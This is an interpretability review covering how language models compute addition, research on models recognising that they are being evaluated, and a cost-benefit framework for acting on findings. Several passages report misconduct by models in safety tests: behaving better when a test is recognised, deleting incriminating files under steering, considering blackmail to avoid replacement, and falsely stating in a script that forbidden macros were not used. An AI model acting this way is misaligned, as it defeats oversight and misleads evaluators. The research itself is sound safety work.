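Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its MLPs with a more readable network of 30 million features, then traced which features drove which others on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

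| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path depends on "lookup-table features", each of which responds to one combination, such as a 6 and a 9. The model has apparently memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

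A network needs some intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a feature adds up one contribution from each number and becomes active when the total is above zero. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5.

The Anthropic team tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed but the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the paths explain the result only approximately. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size path but did not affect the last-digit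 path.

The same lookup feature also worked outside arithmetic problems. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features active while it produced the answer belonged to the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's description of its method in place of testing its internals.

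The last-digit path adds modulo 10, but it uses a lookup table instead of the trigonometry found in toy networks. This difference may be partly an effect of the method, because a network trained to find separate features could represent a circle with period 10 as ten features, one for each last digit. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

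### Months, weekdays and hours

The toy result predicts that a large model will use rotation to answer modular questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, so it could rotate August by half a turn. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found that the model instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

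Researchers found the addition step at layer 18 of 32. When they patched the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a month question involving August, the model tended to answer "February". Across month questions, this kind of patch produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers correctly without patching. Patching the sum from the August question into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. When sums from other month questions were patched in the same way, the model output the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never output a month.

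This is essentially the second experiment proposed above, and its result favours a reusable sum over separate contributions to the final token. The patching method learned where to intervene from each task separately, so it was not trained to make transfers between tasks succeed. On questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum was still present in 63 percent of interventions, and the error was often in converting the sum to a month.

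The model still used circles to compute the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Using probes for these periods fitted only on ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. In all the tasks, 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer, carried out the addition. They fell into groups that each computed the sum for one period. This makes the two explanations easier to reconcile, because small sets of specialised neurons carry out the addition, but what they compute together is periodic.

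### What periodic structure proves

Finding the toy mechanism's periods in a large model is only weak evidence that the model uses that mechanism. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM (an older type of network) had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data. But a probe for the last digit did well on the transformer's number embeddings and no better than chance on the LSTM's.

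In language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, such probes were almost perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10. This extends the finding about how models represent single numbers to very large models, but it doesn't show how those models add. The patching experiments on the helix are therefore more convincing than the peaks that led to them.

Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition. When the numbers needed several tokens, the networks always developed the periodic structure. Each output token then holds three digits, so producing it requires addition modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. When every number fitted into one token, the structure depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Researchers studying a toy network trained on ordinary sums might therefore never have thought of the clock. Using base 15 instead of base 10 produced periods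 of 3, 5 and 15, which suggests that the periods come from the way people write numbers.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, edited single digits of three-digit sums inside Llama-3-8B, for instance changing 423 to 453. A direction for changing the tens digit worked when Yan had built it from sums with the same hundreds digit, but mostly failed for other hundreds digits unless Yan first rotated it with a fitted map. If the model used a single fixed helix, the same direction should work for every hundreds digit. But Yan made these edits after layer 16, when the sum was already at the last token, so the results may reflect how the model writes an answer more than how it adds.

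The toy network also never has to carry from one digit to the next. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models from 2025 on adding long numbers and found that most errors were either misaligned digits or mistakes on borderline carries, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. These two types made up 87.9 percent of errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent in GPT-5 and 92.4 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so an error rate of 1 percent would lead to wrong answers on about a quarter of sums with 30 borderline carries. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a proposed explanation in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary. The data on frontier models are only behavioural, so they cannot show whether this happens inside those models.

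### Scoring the toy explanation

| Part of the toy explanation | Verdict | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers become angles on circles | Confirmed | Patching supports this in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Several circles together identify the answer | Confirmed | Llama-3.1-8B has separate groups of neurons for different periods |
| The periods are unrelated to decimal digits | Changed | The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
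| Circles are enough | Changed | The helix includes a line, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has a path for rough size |
| Trigonometric identities produce the sum | Open | Nobody has isolated this step, and Haiku's features look more like a lookup table |
| The modulus of the task sets the period | Dropped | Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base 10 |
| The ability to add new pairs appears suddenly | Dropped | The neurons for arithmetic rules developed gradually in Pythia-6.9B |

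The first two verdicts apply most clearly to small sums in mid-sized models. The causal tests described here go no further than Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024.

The toy network guided only some of this work. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Nanda and colleagues with inspiring their proposal, and they took from the toy network the idea of what the circles might be for. But they identified the periods by examining GPT-J, and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported similar features. Nikankin and colleagues started from the language models and doubted that the toy results would extend to them. The Anthropic team also traced Haiku's features before comparing them with earlier explanations, so the partial agreement it found with the clock is an independent finding.

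Feucht and colleagues came closest to using the toy network as a proxy, because they derived a specific prediction from it and tested that prediction in a larger model. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments can all be repeated in two days on one GPU, so the toy network can't have saved them much computation. Its main contribution was a hypothesis they might not otherwise have thought to test.

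## Do small models predict how frontier models represent being tested?

Addition has right answers, so anyone can check a model's sums from outside. Safety is harder to check, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers often place a model in a staged situation, for example one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct, and treat its choice as a sign of what it would do in real use. If the model recognises the staging, it may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, whether the model states it or it shows only in the activations. (The term implies nothing about consciousness.)

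Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) points out that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake. Either way, the test becomes a poor guide to real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

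A model can represent that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output, and neither the representation nor the mention necessarily affects its behaviour. Researchers look for the representation with probes and for mentions by reading the output. To find out whether the representation affects behaviour, they have to strengthen or weaken it and see what changes.

### Probes in Llama-3.3-70B

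In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of testing in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from short questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with one answer that implied a test and one that didn't. The probe was the difference between the average activations at the two kinds of answer. They fitted it at all 80 layers and scored it on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as coming from a test or from ordinary use.

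The score was *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind ranks above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The main probe reached 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for ranking prompts by length and 0.598 for counting special characters. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer using the same prompts, so 0.816 is probably a little too high, but it is still well above the controls.

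They then applied the probe to four existing tests of deception. It classified all the prompts about insider trading as test-like, along with 94 percent of those about deliberate underperformance and 81 percent of those involving role-play. It classified only 37 percent of the prompts in the remaining test as test-like; these were short and close to real situations.

Steering was much less successful. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each intervention restored:

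recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 percent. Steering with the best sparse-autoencoder feature recovered 25 percent. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83 percent.

Even the 25 percent recovery may not reflect any change in evaluation awareness. The questions have four options, so a model too disrupted to follow its instructions might answer at random and get 25 percent right. That would count as a recovery of (25 − 15.6) / 43, or 22 percent. A feature for Japanese emoticons, chosen as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8 percent.

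The failure of the probes is not conclusive either. The intervention may have been too weak, since steering strengths were at most 1 on vectors scaled to a standard length. The prompt also instructed the model to underperform, so this behavior need not have depended on whether the model represented the situation as a test.

### Can the probe score follow a power law?

If evaluation awareness grew predictably with size, outsiders could estimate it in closed models without looking inside them. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They used the question pairs and benchmark from the Llama study on models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that the best probe score follows a power law:

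|AUROC − 0.5| = aNᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants.

The data behind this trend are limited. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten in its four families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one of GPT-OSS. The others are presumably from the Qwen2.5 family, which Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis because they suspected that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. But the Qwen scores also didn't rise with size, so leaving them out makes the trend look more general than it is.

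Gemma 3 is the only family with enough sizes to show a curve on its own, and its largest model was an outlier. The paper fits a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or measure of fit. For GPT-OSS-20B, the score also changed substantially with the chat template, so it doesn't depend on size alone.

A more basic problem with the formula is that a rising power law has no ceiling, while AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. If the distance is 0.1 at one billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion, the exponent is log 3 / log 70, or about 0.26. The curve then reaches 0.5 at around 500 billion parameters and predicts an AUROC of 1.10 at one trillion.

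A bounded score can look like a power law over a limited range, but the fit is then least reliable for the largest models. It would be better to fit a quantity without a ceiling, such as

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If both groups of prompts have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages, measured in units of that spread. An AUROC of 0.816 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.27, and d′ can keep growing however well the probe does.

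Chaudhary and colleagues also say that their law can forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Even a law that fit perfectly could not forecast behaviour, because they measured only how well a probe separates two sets of prompts.

### Eleven models in three families

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested the power law on more model sizes per family. Manek built the probes from the same 203 question pairs and used a benchmark with 200 prompts of each kind. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use.

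| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
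| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

Scores do not rise steadily with size in any model family. They go up and down in Qwen2.5 and fall in Gemma 2. A Llama model with one billion parameters has the highest score, above the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found in a model 70 times as large. That small model gave a usable answer only 60 percent of the time when asked directly. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark and found no sign of it in any of them, including Qwen, so contamination is a weak reason for leaving Qwen out.

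The best layer for probing is near the end of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models but much earlier in the largest ones. In the two Llama models, which are close in size, it is in the middle. Someone who used Qwen2.5-3B as a proxy would therefore look in the last layers of Qwen2.5-32B, but the best probe is near the beginning.

Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. Another possibility is that the distinction can be detected from the individual tokens alone. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 means the first one, and Manek recorded the activations entering each layer. The activations entering the first layer are only each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that the model looks up for that token before any processing.

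At that point, the activation on an answer depends only on whether the answer is A or B, so averaging over the question pairs leaves only the difference between the two letters' embeddings. If the set-up was as described, a direction with no information about testing scored 0.754, presumably because test prompts and prompts from ordinary use contain different words.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives another reason to doubt these probes. It varied the format of prompts separately from whether they came from a benchmark. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts. A high AUROC may therefore show only that a model represents multiple-choice formatting, which nearly every language model does.

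### Saying and steering in six models

Heidari and colleagues compared what models represent with what they say. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "a real user" versus "an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every probe separated ordinary conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

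The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers per model on the benchmark and had GPT-5.4 rate each from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically). Between 94 and 99.8 percent of the answers scored 0. Across prompts, these ratings correlated with the probe's score at less than 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

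The correlation is low partly because the statements are rare. If 5 percent of answers score above 0, even perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The results show that the probe poorly predicts what a model will say on a given prompt, but not that the two are unrelated.

Steering did affect what the models said. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the six models by pushing their activations toward "evaluator". The average rating rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. In both families the smaller model would have been a misleading guide to the larger one, at least for the size of the effect. However, they steered Olmo3-32B only at layers 22 to 40, so they may have missed the layers where steering works best.

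The Olmo developers also publish versions of their models from different stages of training. The probe already worked in the versions trained only on general text. It improved when the developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, then changed little in later stages. During the same fine-tuning stage, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that showed any sign of awareness of being tested rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent.

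None of these measurements tested whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to use Python type hints (notes saying what kind of data a piece of code expects) during tests but not in deployment. Steering then made the model act as if deployed, even during tests. However, the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, and few open-weight models have a natural equivalent. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

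### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Natural examples did appear in a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model called out or refused suspicious scenarios in about 13 percent of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 made unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6 percent of the institute's own scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when the institute asked it to classify scenarios as tests or real use, so it had apparently become more likely to mention a test without becoming much better at recognizing one.

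Stated awareness is easy to find, but a model might also recognise a test without saying so, so Anthropic examined the model's activations before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and used it to compare the final model with an early version from the later stages of training. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features that strengthened most were related to fakery, with labels including "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". These features barely changed on ordinary documents.

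A second method exaggerated the effect of training by changing the model's logits:

amplified = final + α(final − earlier).

At α = 0 this is the final model, and larger values move it further in the direction training moved it. With α = 1, the model wrote more often that it was being tested, and often did so sooner.

For the causal test, the researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were autoencoder features, including those above. Each of the other four was the difference between a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token, and repeated the experiment with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the ten chosen ones.

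The main test set had 100 scenarios staged to tempt the model into a misaligned action. Without steering, the model said it was being tested in over 80 percent of them and never took the misaligned action. Each of the 14 vectors significantly reduced the remarks about testing. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some vectors, rose to between 1 and 5 percent for many, and reached at most 8 to 9 percent. Steering with random features also reduced the remarks, though by less, and produced no misaligned actions. The general disruption from steering therefore explains part of the drop in remarks about testing, but not the rise in misaligned actions.

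The results varied between test sets:

| Test set | Said it was a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, company emails revealed that the model had been leaking trade secrets to students and that a compliance scan was coming. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files. With the vector for "testing" subtracted, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The original refusal did not mention a test, so the model may have refused because it recognized one without saying so.

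Anthropic looked for the same link without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features for fakery were slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. This makes it more plausible that the features matter in normal operation, but they explained only a small part of the variation.

### From 0 to 8 percent

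In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the audit as a success for simple methods. They write that the measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0 percent because the model recognised the tests, and that steering revealed a rate of roughly 8 percent.

Both numbers are in the system card, but 8 percent is the result for the most effective vector on one test set, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use or of its average rate under steering. Nanda and colleagues also say that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no evidence that the model intended to fool evaluators, and suggests that recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more prominent.

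According to Nanda and colleagues, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic matched the random features to the length of the other autoencoder features but did not standardize the length of the prompt-pair vectors, so the largest effect may have no random control of equal strength. A vector might also combine evaluation awareness with something else, such as a general tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs do not refer to good or bad behaviour, but it cannot rule it out.

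The steered model misbehaved mostly by complying. In longer conversations with the automated auditor, it went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. For example, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers downstream. The file deletion fits this description less well, since nobody told the model to delete the files. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning or made it take every action a scenario offered without much thought.

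Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action no more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 percent of the scenarios designed to tempt it. With 100 prompts, a difference between 8 or 9 percent and 11 percent could easily be chance. The comparison is clearer for research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 percent of the time and the steered Sonnet 4.5 only a few percent. The earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 did exceed Sonnet 4's rate under some steering vectors. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of the improvement over previous models.

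Jan Leike of Anthropic similarly argues in *Alignment is not solved* that evaluation awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the overall progress. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had caused much of the awareness, and the final model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. This is encouraging, because if the model had behaved well only when it recognized a test, reducing its awareness should have made it look more misaligned. But the training of Opus 4.5 may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the dataset.

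### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

The Sonnet 4.5 audit looked for evaluation awareness with vectors chosen in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a more open-ended method on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a natural language autoencoder, the kind of model pair that Vitenko used to describe activations in words, without telling it what to look for.

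In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, and it declined. In one transcript, its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Such descriptions often contain false details, so a single phrase is weak evidence. For a more systematic measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never said that it was being tested.

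They had no way to observe what the model really recognised, so they checked whether the measure moved as expected under three changes:

- They compared tests with real use. Only 2 of 50 coding conversations by Anthropic's own staff counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model toward and away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six.
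- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise.

Of these checks, steering is perhaps the least independent, because it adds a vector for "testing" to the same activations that the autoencoder then describes. The other two change the text, so the descriptions may partly reflect the text instead of any recognition by the model. Vitenko found that descriptions of larger Qwen models mostly reflected the text that both models had read. The 5 percent threshold is also hard to distinguish from noise, because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model stated openly.

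In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and built a steering vector from the edit, using the same method as Vitenko. Adding the vector at a single token made odd answers much more common and worked better than adding a random vector. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the model was probably using its representation of the reward.

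Anthropic used the same method in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model used macros in a task that forbade them and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not. This is awareness of being graded, which is closely related to awareness of being tested.

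### Which predictions reached a frontier model

Anthropic built its steering vectors from each Claude model's own activations, and nobody transferred a probe or steering vector from an open-weight model into Claude. Any agreement between the open-weight and Claude results therefore comes from independent findings.

The results agree most clearly that a model can represent being tested without mentioning it. Probes showed this in the open-weight models, and a different method showed it in Opus 4.6. The formatting problem affects the two results differently, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded prompts to see whether the signal would change.

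Fine-tuning strengthened the signal in the Olmo models, much as later training strengthened the features for fakery in Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 result came almost a year earlier, so the Olmo result confirmed it rather than predicting it.

Steering also changed statements about testing in both studies. Heidari and colleagues could make them more frequent but had almost none to remove, while Anthropic could remove them because Sonnet 4.5 made so many. Using Llama-3.3-70B as the proxy, where steering was weak, would have suggested that behaviour would hardly change, while using the model organism would have suggested a large change. The change in Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was between the two, and appeared only on some test sets.

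The claims about size and depth remain untested in a frontier model. Manek's largest model had 32 billion parameters. Anthropic compared versions of one model from different points in training, so it did not test whether the signal grows with the number of parameters. The autoencoder for Sonnet 4.5 covered only the middle layer, and the one for Opus 4.6 covered only a layer two-thirds of the way through, so neither could show whether the signal is strongest in the first layers. A laboratory could settle both questions by fitting the same probe at every layer of several models from one family, using prompts whose format does not show whether they are tests.

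Small models may be poor proxies for the behaviour of frontier models, because they rarely act differently when they recognise a test. Nanda and colleagues propose using the best current models instead. They want to suppress evaluation awareness in future systems, which nobody can study yet, and they describe Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best proxies available.

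## How much confirmation is needed before acting?

Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for how much confirmation a finding needs before someone acts on it. Barez and colleagues write that the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and that pass marks in their own evaluation scheme may have little theoretical basis. Other proposals are just as tentative. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims that a circuit is the smallest one for a task, with items such as held-out data and stability across random seeds.

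Mechanistic Validity's *Cross-Scale Transfer* sets numerical cut-offs for comparing circuits found separately in three sizes of GPT-2. It matches components by role and relative depth, then divides the number of matches by the size of the larger model's circuit. Above 70 percent, the circuit counts as independent of model size. Between 40 and 70 percent, only its core counts as independent, and below 30 percent the circuit is probably specific to one size. The project gives no reason for these cut-offs and doesn't cover results between 30 and 40 percent.

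How much confirmation is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. A badly chosen experiment wastes a week, while a mistaken claim that a model is safe could do serious harm.

### Weighing costs against evidence

Suppose that acting on a true finding gains B and acting on a false one loses C, both compared with not acting. If the finding is true with probability p, the expected value of acting is

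pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

Here is an invented example. A laboratory has found a direction for truth in a small model and is thinking of using it to change how it trains a large one. Before any test in the large model, the laboratory gives the finding a probability of 0.5. A false finding would spoil an expensive training run, at nine times the value of a true one, so C = 9B and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. The laboratory has two tests:

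| Test in the large model | Chance of passing if the finding holds | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Steering | 70% | 10% | 7 |

A test's likelihood ratio is the chance of passing if the finding holds in the large model, divided by the chance of passing if it doesn't. Each pass multiplies the odds that the finding holds by that test's ratio. The odds start at 1 to 1. Passing the probe test, which has a ratio of 3, raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the finding also passes the steering test, which has a ratio of 7, the odds become 21 to 1, a probability of about 0.95, and the laboratory should act. Neither test is enough alone, since even passing the steering test gives a probability of only 0.875.

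Failures count too. With these numbers, one pass and one failure cancel out exactly and leave the probability at 0.5, whichever test failed. Two failures lower it to about 0.05. (These chances of failure assume that the tests work properly, which is what positive controls are for.)

The same numbers show how much the tests are worth. Without them the laboratory would not act, and would gain nothing. With them it acts only if both pass. The chance that the finding is true and passes both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315, and the chance that it is false and passes both is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015. The expected gain is

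0.315B − 0.015 × 9B = 0.18B.

If the two tests together cost more than 0.18B, the laboratory should drop the idea without testing it. The laboratory can spend less by running one test at a time and stopping at the first failure. The probe test passes 60 percent of the time overall and the steering test 40 percent. Starting with the probe is therefore cheaper if it costs less than two thirds as much as steering, as it usually does.

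### When a pass is worth less than it seems

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If both tests use a dataset in which true statements tend to be shorter than false ones, a direction that tracks length could pass both. If false findings that passed the probe test also pass the steering test 35 percent of the time instead of 10, the second ratio falls from 7 to 2. Two passes then give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86, which is too low for the laboratory to act. Repeating the steering test on a fresh dataset would help more than adding a third test on the old one.

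Searching for a good result has a similar effect. The 10 percent chance of a false pass applies to a single layer chosen in advance. A researcher who steers at ten layers and reports the best one has a 65 percent chance of a false pass, if the layers behave independently. Even if a true finding always passes under these conditions, the ratio is only about 1.5, and passing both tests gives a probability of 0.82. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical tests that remain valid when researchers scan many candidates, refine their hypotheses and stop whenever they like.

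Analysis settings can matter as much as the data. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale preregistered a plan covering seven choices that an analyst has to make, with every option taken from a published implementation. Mahale ran all 15,840 combinations of these options on the name-tracking task in GPT-2 Small and converted each circuit into a standard written statement.

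Fewer than half of the combinations produced a statement. Among those that did, two combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time, and the most common statement accounted for only 41.1 percent. The median overlap between circuits was only 4 percent. These figures come from one old model and one task, so they may be better elsewhere, but a laboratory would be wise to repeat its test under several reasonable settings and count how often the finding passes.

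A result close to the threshold for passing also takes many more measurements to confirm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds that the number needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the result's distance from the threshold. Suppose a circuit has to account for at least 80 percent of a behaviour. Confirming that it does takes about 25 times as many measurements if the true figure is 82 percent than if it is 90 percent.

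### Which actions need the most evidence

The table ranks five things that someone might do with a finding. The costs are invented, and only their order is meant seriously.

| Action | What happens if the finding is false | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next experiment | A few days' work is lost | 0.1B | 0.09 |
| Publish a general claim | Other researchers build on a mistake | 2B | 0.67 |
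| Add a monitor | Users face false alarms, and staff trust a faulty safeguard | 4B | 0.80 |
| Change training | An expensive run produces a worse model | 9B | 0.90 |
| Rest a safety claim on the finding | A company releases a dangerous model | 99B | 0.99 |

A finding that starts at a probability of 0.5 needs a likelihood ratio of C divided by B. The first action therefore needs no confirmation in the large model, which is why small models are useful for exploration. The last action needs a ratio of 99, but the two tests above give a combined ratio of only 21. A third independent test with a ratio of about 5 would raise that to about 105, which is enough.

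The order can change with the details. Publishing is less risky if the claim covers only the models tested, and a monitor does little harm if a person checks each alarm. Doing nothing also has risks. If a model has no other protection against a kind of misuse, even a mediocre monitor may be worth adding, because B is then large.

Safety claims are also difficult because they are often claims that something doesn't exist. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a single example can show that some circuit of a given size is sufficient for a behaviour, but to show that no smaller circuit is sufficient, a researcher has to rule out every one. The circuit in Chinchilla had 45 of the model's roughly 5,200 components, and there are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 44 components from those 5,200.

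The strength of a claim like "this model has no circuit for deception" depends on how much of the model was analyzed. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no such circuit, although there is one in the other 70 percent. They recommend that researchers report their coverage, for instance by saying that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores. They also warn that a mechanism can be missing from a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model and still be present in the model. This warning applies even more to a small proxy model, which isn't built to reconstruct the target.

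### Claims that need a causal test

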